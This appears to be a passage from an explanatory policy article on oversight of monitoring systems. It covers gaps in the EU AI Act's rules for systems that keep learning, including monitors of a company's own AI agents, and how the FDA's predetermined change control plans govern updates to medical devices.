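The rule would probably cover a system like the Dutch benefits model, but many other monitors would fall outside it. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and its list of sensitive areas doesn't include monitoring a company's own AI agents. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" when an engineer raises its threshold or adds a suppression rule. The article doesn't specify a test, a minimum recall or an audit of unflagged items, so a developer could comply by using measures that nobody has shown to work. The missing technical standards might eventually fill some of these gaps.

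Since a change in the law in December 2022, medical device manufacturers have been able to include a predetermined change control plan when they submit a device to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be made and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Any change outside the plan may need one.

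A manager who had committed in advance to a minimum recall, a particular reference set and a list of permitted changes couldn't raise the threshold to save money and justify it afterwards. The EU Act includes a milder version of this idea. Changes that a developer specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require another assessment.

The FDA's system applies only to medical devices, and manufacturers choose whether to submit a plan. The agency reviews the method in advance and doesn't normally approve each update, so the manufacturer is responsible for the data labels. If the records count successful warnings as false alarms, a device could pass its agreed test after every update and still miss more and more patients.
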